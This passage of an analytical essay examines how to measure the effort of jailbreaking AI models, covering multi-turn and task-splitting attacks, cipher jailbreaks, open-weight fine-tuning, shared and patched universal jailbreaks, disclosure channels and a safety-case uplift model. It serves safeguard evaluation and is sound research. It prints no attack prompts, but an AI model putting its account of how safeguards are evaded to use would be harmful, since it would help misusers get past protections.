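Defences affect these routes differently. Closing accounts sooner hinders an attacker whose prompts raise many flags, but it does not stop one who has downloaded an open model.

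The usual counts don't measure the effort of splitting a task into parts. If every part looks innocent, the model answers each one on the first try and no safeguard visibly fails, so a log would contain one query per success. The effort goes into planning the parts and combining the answers, which the log doesn't record.

Prompts may not matter much when a model's weights are open. The AI Security Institute tested a safeguard for open protein models in which the developer removes dangerous data before training, and found it effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. To defeat this safeguard, an attacker has to put the missing knowledge back, so her effort is most naturally measured in training data and computing power.

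A common unit would need an exchange rate between these resources. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to set one for account bans. Red-teamers keep their accounts during the main test, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team works out how much time to add by looking for ways around the developer's identity checks.

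Counting each ban as the time needed to replace the account puts bans and working hours on one scale, but that time depends on how attackers get their accounts. If an attack uses up 20 accounts and each takes three hours to replace, the bans add 60 hours. If a reseller can supply a new account in ten minutes, the bans add a little over three hours. Testers can't legally try every method, so Clymer and colleagues allow for expert judgement about the illegal ones. That judgement probably has to cover stolen accounts.

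Some resources can't replace others in any quantity. For example, no number of extra queries lets an attacker edit the weights of a closed model. Where one resource can replace another, the cheaper route depends on what the attacker already has, so it may differ between a student with free time on a university's computers and a fraud ring with a stock of stolen logins.

### When conversation changes the ranking

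Models can rank differently under two types of attack even when both use the same chat window. *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report (Conley and Chang, 2026), compared 15 closed models under single-turn attacks, which use one prompt, and multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can adapt over a conversation. The table gives success rates for six of the models.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
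|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning look equally weak against single-prompt attacks. Of all 15 models, Nova 2 Lite has the lowest attack success rate in conversation and Grok has the highest. GPT-5.4 is far stronger than Nova 2 Lite against single prompts but far weaker in conversation.

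Cisco sells security products, so it stands to gain if buyers conclude that models need more testing and protection. Conley and Chang break down the single-turn results by content such as hate speech and profanity, but the multi-turn results by categories such as murder and prompt extraction. If the two tests used different requests, part of the reordering comes from the requests and not from the conversation. Conley and Chang also tested models without the filters a finished product might have, and chose prompts partly because they were known to work well.

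These figures also measure success rates, not effort. Conley and Chang count success per attack, and the multi-turn data contain almost five attacks per conversation, so the share of conversations in which at least one attack succeeds could be much higher than the rates in the table.

Still, the gaps are too large to be sampling noise, and several run in opposite directions. A tester who measures effort with single prompts can't assume the same ranking holds for conversations.

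The two Grok rows show that a route also includes the model's settings. Turning on reasoning halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on what is otherwise the same model, so an effort figure for "Grok 4.1 Fast" would be ambiguous without the reasoning setting.

### Harms, providers and open weights

The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the target. Davies said in a December 2025 talk that, for one model, his team at the AI Security Institute needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. When the team compared the latest models from different providers, the times ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

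These are round numbers from a talk, but taken at face value, the type of harm made a 30-fold difference within one model, while the provider made a tenfold difference. On these figures, a buyer would learn more from knowing the type of harm than from knowing which company made the model.

Davies attributes the gap between harms to developers deliberately investing in defences against a narrow set of misuse requests. He thinks this also explains why outsiders get a confusing picture. A company reports that its new model is robust, and within hours people post toxic answers from it online. The report and the posts can both be accurate because they concern different defences.

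Any single figure for such a model averages unlike things. The mean of five hours and ten minutes is two hours and 35 minutes, which is wrong for both harms. If a tester covered ten categories, and one took five hours while the other nine took ten minutes each, the mean would fall to 39 minutes. Testing additional lightly defended categories would lower it further, even though the model hadn't changed. The computing totals from Ehghaghi and colleagues have the same problem.

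A low figure in some categories may also reflect sensible priorities. Few people would want a developer to take resources away from safeguards against biological weapons to make insults as hard to get as help with a pathogen.

Safeguards can also improve unevenly from one model to the next, so whether the newer model is safer can depend on what the attacker wants. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's expert found ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3, and the random search found more universal jailbreaks for it overall.

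For open weights, Davies said there had been much less progress, because attackers can change the weights directly and remove any guardrails. The summary published with his talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise, but he didn't give that number in the talk. The institute describes these models as "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse", according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Even a reliable multiple would be hard to interpret, because it would compare time spent looking for prompts that work on a closed model with time spent on an open one, where the attacker may not need to look for prompts.

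### What counts as a universal jailbreak

Testers mostly agree on the idea of a universal jailbreak but not on when an attacker has achieved one. Sharma and colleagues define it as a method that works on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain and produces highly detailed answers. Their own test required answers to all ten questions, but the answers needed only half as much detail as an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues restate the definition with "a majority" in place of "vast majority".

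Clymer and colleagues set the highest standard for success. They require a procedure that turns any question into a prompt whose answer is "the same as unrestricted access would provide". The procedure must also be automatic or trivial to carry out by hand, so a method doesn't count if an expert has to adapt it to each question.

FAR.AI's 75% threshold means succeeding on 54 of a domain's 72 requests. Half of the requests are technically specific, and the other half are plainer requests with obvious harmful intent. A jailbreak could therefore meet the threshold by succeeding on all 36 plainer requests and only 18 of the technical ones. Because the technical requests are split equally among six topics, it could fail on every technical request about three of those topics and still count as universal.

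The number of questions matters as much as the percentage. The table shows a jailbreak's chance of passing each test, assuming it works on a fixed share of requests and each result is independent.

| Test | Passes if it works on 90% of requests | Passes if it works on 75% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI: at least 54 of 72 | Over 99% | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2025: all 10 | 35% | 6% |
| Anthropic, 2026, universal: all 8 | 43% | 10% |
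| Anthropic, 2026, high-risk: at least 6 of 8 | 96% | 68% |

Suppose a team finds a new jailbreak every 30 hours, and each one works on 90% of requests. Under FAR.AI's rule, timing would almost always stop at 30 hours. Under the rule Anthropic used in 2025, it would stop after about 86 hours on average, even though the model and the attackers were the same. In practice, Anthropic's participants knew the questions and could tailor their prompts to them, so the real difference would probably be smaller.

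Six out of eight is also 75%, so a vulnerability that Anthropic calls high-risk meets FAR.AI's percentage threshold for a universal jailbreak. By that threshold, the oldest version of the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested had 13 universal jailbreaks instead of four, and the production version had one instead of zero.

Relabelling the results this way wouldn't make them comparable, because the two organisations grade individual answers differently. FAR.AI requires an answer to contain at least half of the harmful points on a list. Anthropic requires it to get at least half the score of an unguarded model. If the unguarded model covers 80% of the points, an answer that covers 40% passes Anthropic's test but fails FAR.AI's.

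The standard can also shift within a single paper. For the oldest version, Cunningham and colleagues count four universal jailbreaks that elicited half the detail of an unguarded model. For the two-stage and production versions, they report that no attack elicited answers to every question in detail "similar" or "comparable" to an unguarded model's. A jailbreak that elicited half the detail could therefore count as a success under the first standard but not the second.

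### Whether the answers are any good

All these tests measure whether the model complied, but a detailed answer can still be wrong. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says in a caption to the 40-fold comparison that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

It's hard to check a model's instructions for a weapon, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured accuracy on questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions, for example about mathematics, and then jailbroke them. In one version of the test, they reworded sums to involve bombs so that a model's ordinary safety training would block them. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

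tax = (accuracy without the refusals − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without the refusals

Accuracy under the jailbreak is measured only on questions where the jailbreak worked, so refusals don't count as wrong answers. With some attacks the model lost almost no accuracy, while with others it lost up to 92% of its accuracy, even though the attacks got past refusals about equally often.

A tax this large can raise an effort figure more than tenfold. Suppose an attack takes 20 queries per jailbreak on a model that normally gets 90% of questions right. With no tax, the attacker gets one correct answer for about every 22 queries. With a tax of 92%, only about 7% of her answers are correct, so she needs about 278 queries for each correct one. She also has to work out which of about 14 answers to trust.

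Newer models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken than the older models Nikolić and colleagues used. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. One cause is that stronger models are better at decoding ciphers, which 19 of the jailbreaks use to disguise text.

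The average is a poor guide to the attacks that matter most, because most of the 28 attacks rarely got past Anthropic's current classifiers. Zhu and colleagues found one clear exception, the automated attack by Davies and colleagues. It got past the classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Some of the ciphers got through on half or more of the prompts, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

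Zhu and colleagues work for Anthropic and tested only its models. Their conclusion, that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable, goes against their employer's interest, which makes it more believable. But they tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and reported the best one for each jailbreak. An attacker without an answer key would have to guess which was best or practise on questions with known answers.

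The tax hasn't disappeared, either. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on questions that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average. FAR.AI cites this study as showing that the tax disappears as models become more capable, which overstates the results. A real weapons project is probably more like the task with many steps than like multiple-choice questions.

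Percentages of lost accuracy also understate the damage on multiple-choice tests, where a model can score by guessing. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult four-option science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. The second result is a loss of 56% by the usual formula, but guessing alone would score 25%, so the model lost about 85% of its advantage over chance.

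### Fixing the protocol

Testers could reasonably respond to these differences by choosing one domain, one route, one set of requests and one definition of success, and reporting effort only within that protocol. FAR.AI already does most of this. It sends every model the same requests through a chat API, with at most a few scripted follow-ups, and reports each domain separately.

A fixed protocol can show that one model resists a given kind of attack better than another, or that a new version is weaker than the last in a particular domain, as FAR.AI's results for Grok do. Disagreements about how to define success also matter less, because every model is tested against the same definition, even if it is arbitrary.

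But FAR.AI's fixed protocol doesn't cover adaptive attacks or models working as agents, and it doesn't check whether answers are accurate. Cisco's results suggest that a ranking from one route may not hold on another.

Testers could add more protocols, but covering the six routes in the first table across five domains already requires 30 figures per model, before anyone varies the settings. Few organisations have the resources to measure them all, and some routes don't exist for some models.

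The 30 figures would also be in different units. An attacker who wants one kind of help will take the route easiest for her, so the figure that matters for each harm is the lowest of the six. Finding it means comparing hours of conversation with numbers of accounts and time on a graphics card, which again requires an exchange rate.

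## What happens to the number when a jailbreak is shared

Even a fixed protocol measures the effort of an attacker who does her own searching. In practice, people post jailbreaks on forums, share them in private chats or sell them, and anyone who gets a copy can skip the search. Discovery effort is the effort of finding a jailbreak for the first time, and reuse effort is the effort of obtaining and applying one that someone else has found.

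If n people use the same jailbreak, then

average effort per user = D / n + r

where D is the discovery cost and r is the reuse cost. To take some invented numbers, suppose a jailbreak takes 7 hours to find, and 100 users each spend 15 minutes obtaining and applying it. The search adds 420 / 100 = 4.2 minutes per user, so the average is about 19 minutes. With ten users it would be 57 minutes, and with 1,000 it would be just over 15. The last user spends only 15 minutes, however many came before her.

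Nobody in this example spends 19 minutes. The average makes sense for a group that shares the cost of the search, such as a gang that pays one specialist. But Clymer and colleagues point out that the people who find and share jailbreaks may not intend any misuse. If a hobbyist finds one for fun and posts it, the attackers put no effort into the search, and their only effort is r.

The effort needed to reuse a shared jailbreak can also change. A forum may list many jailbreaks that no longer work, and an attacker has to try them to find one that does. If each takes t minutes to try and a share w of them still work, she will need about t / w minutes on average. At 15 minutes each, with one in four still working, the search takes about an hour. A developer can therefore increase the time an attacker needs without blocking every jailbreak in circulation.

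### What each unit records

Sharing a jailbreak lowers the measured effort in every unit, but by different amounts. Suppose the 7-hour search in the example also took 400 queries, and a later user needs 15 minutes and one query to get her answer. Sharing then cuts effort 28-fold in hours and 400-fold in queries. A conversion rate between hours and queries that was right for the search would be off by a factor of about 14 for reuse.

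| Unit | What it counts for the finder | What it counts for a later user |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | The whole search | Obtaining the jailbreak, trying it and checking the answer |
| Queries | Every failed prompt and the one that worked | About one per question, if the jailbreak still works |
| Tokens | All the text in the search | The jailbreak, the question and the answer |
| FLOPs | The computation that generated the jailbreak | Nothing, if the count covers only that computation |
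| Dollars | API fees, and wages if the tester includes them | The price of a copy, which may be zero, plus API fees |

In the dollar row, the finder pays the search cost and a later user pays the market price, which FAR.AI's figures don't measure. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice attacker might spend. The developer could then train its defences on the jailbreak, although the seller could still sell the same text to someone else.

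Sharing is most a problem for FLOPs as a measure of effort. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that their count applies only to jailbreaks that an algorithm generates, so an attacker who looks up a ready-made jailbreak in a table would count as using zero FLOPs. They add that two of the five attacks they tested start from ready-made prompts or suffixes, so the count misses part of the computation behind those attacks. One of the two, PRS, had the best combination of high success rate and low computation in their comparison, so the omission affects their leading result.

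They reply that ready-made material has little practical value because developers will probably patch it in newer models, making such attacks "inherently short-lived". If that is right, a measure of effort does not need to account for sharing.

### How long public jailbreaks last

The paper's own results give some reason for doubt. Without the text filter that Boreiko and colleagues were studying, PRS succeeded on 82% of requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 97% of requests to the later 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Training had evidently not made the newer model resistant to the template. But this is weak evidence about copying the template alone, because PRS also searches for a new suffix for each model.

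The most direct evidence on how public jailbreaks age comes from *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which compiles 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted universal jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. A typical entry had a placeholder for the user's question, so applying it took seconds.

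Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. New jailbreaks were clearly appearing, but most of those circulating in December were still similar enough to the ones from February for the old detector to catch them.

They then retrained the detector every week, using its own verdicts as labels. At a setting where it wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand, retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. By the reuse formula, someone who picked jailbreaks at random would need about 25 tries to get one past the fixed detector and about 330 to get one past the retrained detector. At a minute per try, that is about 25 minutes and five and a half hours. The true figures would be higher, since a prompt that gets past the detector may still fail on the model.

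This supports Boreiko and colleagues, provided that a developer runs such a detector and keeps it up to date. But the data may make the defender's job look easier than it is. Piet and colleagues sampled JailbreakChat entries in proportion to their net votes, which accumulate. An old, popular jailbreak that had stopped working would keep appearing until enough users changed their votes or voted it down, so the sample may have changed more slowly than real attacks did. They also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. The study measures whether a detector recognises public jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how long any of them kept working on a particular chatbot.

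In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's researchers built new attacks from the ideas behind public jailbreak prompts. They expected the exact prompts to be less effective because developers patch widely circulated attacks, but they report no test of this. The adapted versions succeeded on Grok and Gemini, which shows that the ideas behind a jailbreak can keep working after they become public.

An attacker can find the parts of some of these jailbreaks with about 15 minutes of web searching, but still has to combine them and test the result. Adapting a known idea in this way is a third kind of effort, usually greater than copying a working jailbreak and less than inventing one. When a developer blocks the exact text of a jailbreak, the attacker's effort probably rises only to the level of adapting it.

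Boreiko and colleagues also expected newer models to fix the problem, and FAR.AI's results are mixed. FAR.AI's combinations, most of which drew on public ideas, produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors. But against the expert's combinations, Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 only in biology. Public techniques seem to stop working quickly only where a developer works to block them.

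### From one model to another

A jailbreak that works on several models lowers the effort needed to attack all of them. Of the 500 combinations from FAR.AI's expert, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI doesn't say how many worked on both, but at least 116 must have, though perhaps in different domains, because the two totals together exceed 500 by 116. At least half of the combinations that broke Gemini therefore also broke Grok, even though the expert had not tailored them to any model.

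This transfer has limits, since none of the 500 broke the Claude or GPT models. FAR.AI also shows three techniques that consistently raised success rates across domains on both Grok and Gemini, and three whose effect depended on the model and the domain.

An effort figure for one model can therefore go out of date because of work on another. If someone posts a jailbreak for Grok, finding one for Gemini from scratch takes as much effort as before, but an attacker may no longer need to do so because the Grok jailbreak may also work on Gemini. A patch to one company's filters doesn't protect another company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that attackers will probably try other models when one refuses them, so a jailbreak that one developer has blocked can stay useful elsewhere.

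### How fast developers respond

How quickly a developer can patch a jailbreak depends on what it has to change. According to Piet and colleagues, retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate detector is much quicker to update, and Piet and colleagues retrained theirs weekly. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer updates both its classifiers and its model every 24 hours, using jailbreaks found in its logs, on the internet or through a bounty.

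Clymer and colleagues also suggest how to test patching. They expect a real attacker to benefit from only a few answers a day, whereas a red-teamer who finds a jailbreak could rush through the whole list of test requests before the next daily update. In their test, the developer therefore patches after 24 hours or three successful requests, whichever comes first. If jailbreaks are rare, the developer can make several variations of each one and give them to different red-teamers, to see how far each gets before the patch. Clymer and colleagues propose this to reduce noise in the results, but it would also show how much a shared jailbreak helps the people who receive it.

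Outsiders don't know how quickly AI developers fix jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that many have no proper channel for receiving reports. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the email without telling him.

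Google has said fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right about different repairs, since a filter can learn to recognise an attack long before the model learns to resist it.

Confidentiality agreements also restrict the people best placed to say how long a jailbreak survived. Anthropic's bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks without the company's consent, even ones it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that these agreements leave it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 explicitly allows such warnings.

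Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and both authors want an independent body to handle reports, so they are not neutral about the current system. They propose that this body publish how long each model's developer takes to fix a jailbreak, which would help settle the question whatever one thinks of their other proposals. A tester could use that time to estimate how long a shared jailbreak would reduce an attacker's effort to that of reusing it.

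### When a universal jailbreak becomes public

How quickly a jailbreak must be patched depends on how long the attacker needs the model. Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The simulated attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Their attempts start at random times, and the simulation tracks how the yearly risk changes after the jailbreak becomes available.

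The risk rises and then plateaus. In Clymer and colleagues' example, it crosses the developer's threshold about three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer has committed to responding within one month, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model, so it has time to act. Both periods are illustrative, since Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary and the three months depend on the example values they used in their risk model.

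The simulation rests on three assumptions:

- Once the safeguards fail, the model is as helpful to attackers as it would be with no safeguards at all.
- How fast an attacker's chance of success grows depends only on her current chance and on the model she is using.
- The release of the jailbreak doesn't change how many attempts people make or when they start.

The second assumption lets the simulation handle people who are partway through an attempt. Suppose an attacker has worked for 60 days against the safeguards and has a 2% chance of success, which she would have reached in 20 days without them. When the jailbreak appears, she continues as if she were on day 20 of an attempt without safeguards. She progresses faster from then on but still has most of the work ahead of her, so the risk takes months to build up.

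The first assumption is cautious, since some jailbreaks make a model's answers less accurate. The third is harder to defend because news of a working jailbreak could attract people who would otherwise not have tried. If the number of attempts doubled, the risk would cross the threshold sooner. The three months start when the jailbreak appears, so if the response takes a full month, the developer has two months to notice the jailbreak. That should be plenty of time to find a post on a public forum, but it may not be enough to find a jailbreak that a few people trade privately.

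Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged cyber jailbreak that wasn't even universal. Nobody can shut down access to an open-weight model this way, because users already have their own copies.

The argument doesn't work for harms that need only a few requests. Suppose two attackers each get three answers a day, and one needs 90 answers while the other needs three. A patch after 24 hours leaves the first attacker 87 answers short, but the second already has everything she needs. Clymer and colleagues say their kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm. They also say a one-month response is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone do large-scale damage within days, and they leave such cases as an open question.

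Patching may disrupt even a long project less than it does in the simulation. In the underlying model, attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more. But an attacker who expects a patch tomorrow has a reason to ask all her questions today and save the answers. She could also share them, and no patch would affect those copies. She can't ask in advance about problems she doesn't foresee, though, such as why an experiment failed, so a patch would still slow down a project that runs into trouble.

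### How long a pre-release figure stays valid

Once people share jailbreaks, the effort needed to break a model depends on the date and on what the developer has done since release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that testers find before release that breaking the model takes seven hours. On day 20 someone posts a jailbreak, and an attacker who knows where to look then needs only 15 minutes. The developer blocks the jailbreak on day 27, after which the attacker needs two hours to adapt the idea. The testers' figure is therefore correct only for the first 20 days.

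Figures for strong models can go out of date quickly too. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July 2026 and found no universal jailbreak. On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that someone had found one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. They don't say how much work it took or who else has it. FAR.AI's result doesn't measure how much effort an attacker with a copy of the new jailbreak would need.

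Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer keep measuring attacker effort after release. For as long as the model is in use, their red team would keep looking for jailbreaks, search the internet for new ones and have a budget to buy them on the dark web. Whenever a working jailbreak is in circulation, the red team's results would include the effort of reusing it, as long as the team finds it about as soon as attackers do.

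## Whether a single effort figure can support a deployment decision

Suppose a developer knows that its new model takes seven hours to jailbreak and must decide whether to release it. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute says that developers could make such decisions transparently if they knew which measures of a safeguard to use and what thresholds to set for a given level of risk. The simplest choice would be to measure hours of effort and set a threshold of, say, 100.

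The main argument against basing a deployment decision on a single effort figure is that safeguards prevent harm by making attackers give up before they finish. Whether they give up depends on how much work the safeguards add over a whole project and how much work the attackers will tolerate, and neither can be worked out from a figure such as "seven hours".

### Seven hours once, or seven hours per answer

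Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use two a day. Without safeguards, she would finish in 30 eight-hour working days. If she can find a universal jailbreak in seven hours and use it for all 60 answers, the safeguards add a little less than one working day. If every answer needs its own seven-hour jailbreak, they add 420 hours, or 52.5 working days.

In an intermediate case, the developer blocks each universal jailbreak within a day, so she gets two answers from each and has to find 30 of them, which adds about 26 days.

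Some attackers will give up sooner than others. Suppose the time they are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so the share still trying after t days is exp(−t/30).

| Safeguards | How often she spends seven hours | Total working days | Share of attackers who finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 30 | 37% |
| One universal jailbreak works throughout | Once | 30.9 | 36% |
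| Developer blocks each universal jailbreak within a day | 30 times | 56.3 | 15% |
| Every answer needs its own jailbreak | 60 times | 82.5 | 6% |

Testers could truthfully report "seven hours" for all three sets of safeguards, even though the weakest prevents about 3% of the successes attackers would have had without safeguards and the strongest prevents 83%.

This is a problem for the figures that testers publish most, because an attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak only once. The institute's seven-hour figure belongs in the second row unless the developer blocks the jailbreak. Even 100 hours, the discovery time that one person reported for Anthropic's exchange classifier, would cut the share of attackers who finish only to 24%. The third row shows why it matters whether a universal jailbreak is publicly known. Anthropic's risk report covers such jailbreaks in a separate section,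 which includes evidence on their availability and on how the company deals with them.

The result depends just as much on the attackers. In the next table, the safeguards stay the same and only the mean time attackers are willing to spend changes.

| Mean time attackers will spend | No safeguards | Seven hours once | Seven hours per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5.0% | 4.6% | 0.03% |
| 30 days | 36.8% | 35.7% | 6.4% |
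| 300 days | 90.5% | 90.2% | 76.0% |

Among attackers who would otherwise have finished, requiring seven hours per answer stops almost everyone in the least persistent group but only 16% in the most persistent group. The effect also depends on how the times at which attackers give up are distributed. If every attacker gave up after exactly 30.5 days, requiring seven hours just once would stop them all.

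Averaging the effort of different attackers can also hide how many would succeed. Suppose half of them get past the safeguards with no extra time and the other half need 105 extra days. The average is 52.5 days, the same as when every answer needs its own jailbreak. But about 19% of all the attackers would finish, compared with 6% in that case, because nearly all the successes come from the half who are not delayed.

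### From red-teaming to an estimate of harm

Clymer and colleagues, three of whom worked at the institute, describe how a developer could take all this into account. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that releasing an AI assistant would not raise the expected harm from misuse above a set limit, for example in deaths or financial damage per year. It goes through five steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers a whole misuse project. Each stage of the project gets the share of requests that a real attacker would devote to it. The people building the safeguards don't see the set.
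2. Red-teamers try to get useful answers. They can reword a request, split it up or piece together parts of several answers. A grader scores each submission from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer of a model without safeguards).
3. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call this an evasion cost curve.
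4. The developer adds time for account bans, using the separate test of its identity checks. It then combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.
5. An "uplift model" turns the result into an estimate of how much harm the assistant would add each year.

With a universal jailbreak, the curve stays at zero for seven hours and then rises steeply. When every answer needs its own jailbreak, the curve rises by one request every seven hours. Both curves reach the first request at seven hours, so a report of "seven hours" describes only that point and leaves out how they differ afterward.

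Clymer and colleagues want the test to be easier than a real attack, so that it doesn't overstate how well the safeguards work. Red-teamers can start with the easiest requests, although a real attacker would need answers in a particular order. They also learn their score and can try again after five minutes, whereas a real attacker might lose days by following a wrong answer. A more realistic version would penalise wrong submissions heavily, but it works only if the red-teamers don't already know the answers.

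The developer also has to make sure its contractors try hard, so it pays them a bonus for raising the risk estimate, drops those who do much worse than the rest, and hires nobody who owns shares in the company.

### The uplift model

The model compares three situations. In A_none, nobody deploys the assistant. In A_pre, the developer deploys it without safeguards, and in A_post with them. Corrected for a misprint explained below, the equations are

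U(A_post) = R(A_post) − R(A_none)

R(A_none) = aD ∫₀^∞ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

R(A_post) = aD ∫₀^∞ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The symbols mean the following:

- U is the uplift, the expected yearly harm that the assistant adds, and R is the expected yearly harm in a given situation.
- a is the expected number of attempts per year, and D is the expected damage from each success.
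- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t) give the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds in each of the three situations.
- T is the time an attacker is willing to spend, and f_T(t) is its probability density.
- r is the number of requests so far, and Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per day without safeguards.
- E(r) is the total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests, which comes from the evasion cost curves.

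The last equation adds the safeguards. After r answers, the attacker has the same chance of success as she would without them, but getting there has taken her E(r) longer. In the example, r is 60, Q is 2, and E(60) is either 0.9 or 52.5 days.

The paper's equation for R(A_none) has p_pre in place of p_none. Clymer and colleagues define R(A_none) as the risk when nobody deploys the assistant, so they must have meant p_none. With p_pre, the uplift calculation would subtract the risk of the assistant without safeguards, and even useless safeguards would reduce the uplift to zero.

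Calculating uplift in this example also requires the time an attacker needs without the assistant. Suppose that is 60 days, so 14% of attackers finish anyway. If ten people try each year and each success causes $1 billion of damage, the assistant without safeguards adds about $2.3 billion of expected damage a year. With safeguards, the assistant still adds $2.2 billion a year if attackers can find a lasting universal jailbreak in seven hours.

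When every answer needs its own jailbreak, the equations give an uplift of about minus $0.7 billion, as if releasing the assistant made the world safer. This is because the equations assume the attacker keeps asking the assistant for help even when she would finish sooner without it. In reality, she could go back to her old methods, and the uplift would be zero. A developer can fix this by never letting p_post(t) fall below p_none(t). Otherwise, when the developer adds up the total, the false benefit in one kind of misuse could cancel out a real danger in another.

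### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error should overstate the risk. This takes more care for some assumptions than for others.

They assume, for instance, that attackers facing safeguards send the same requests in the same order as they would without them. A sensible attacker would drop the requests that aren't worth the trouble. Suppose ten of the 60 answers account for 20 of the 30 days the assistant saves. If she asks for only those ten, at seven hours each, she finishes in about 49 days. About 20% of attackers would then succeed, compared with 6% if they asked for all 60 and 14% if they didn't use the assistant at all. In this case, the assumption makes the safeguards look more effective than they are.

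The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, so the number of attempts, a, and the damage from each success, D, are the same with or without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It presents nine models of cyberattacks in which AI can change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success or the damage per attack. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, and no single factor played the key role. These estimates are tentative too, but they suggest that a model with only one of AI's effects could miss much of the uplift.

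In the example, suppose that news of the assistant doubles attempts from 10 to 20 a year. With a universal jailbreak available in seven hours, the uplift rises from $2.2 billion to $5.8 billion, even though the evasion cost curves stay the same.

Leaving out other channels can also overstate the risk. The developer in the safety case reports its worst offenders to the authorities, which might deter some people without taking up any of their time. Jailbroken answers may also be less accurate, although Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this in a safety case.

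Expected damage is the same whether attempts tend to succeed together or separately, so the assumption that attempts are independent matters less than it might seem. But sharing a jailbreak lowers E(r) for everyone who receives it, and curves from red-teamers working separately won't show this. Expected damage is also the same for one certain disaster as for a 1% chance of a hundred disasters, though a government might well consider the second worse.

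The safety case also depends on the safeguards staying switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to these platforms. Red-teaming the public service couldn't have revealed this, however good the resulting effort figure was.

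### The numbers that experts have to guess

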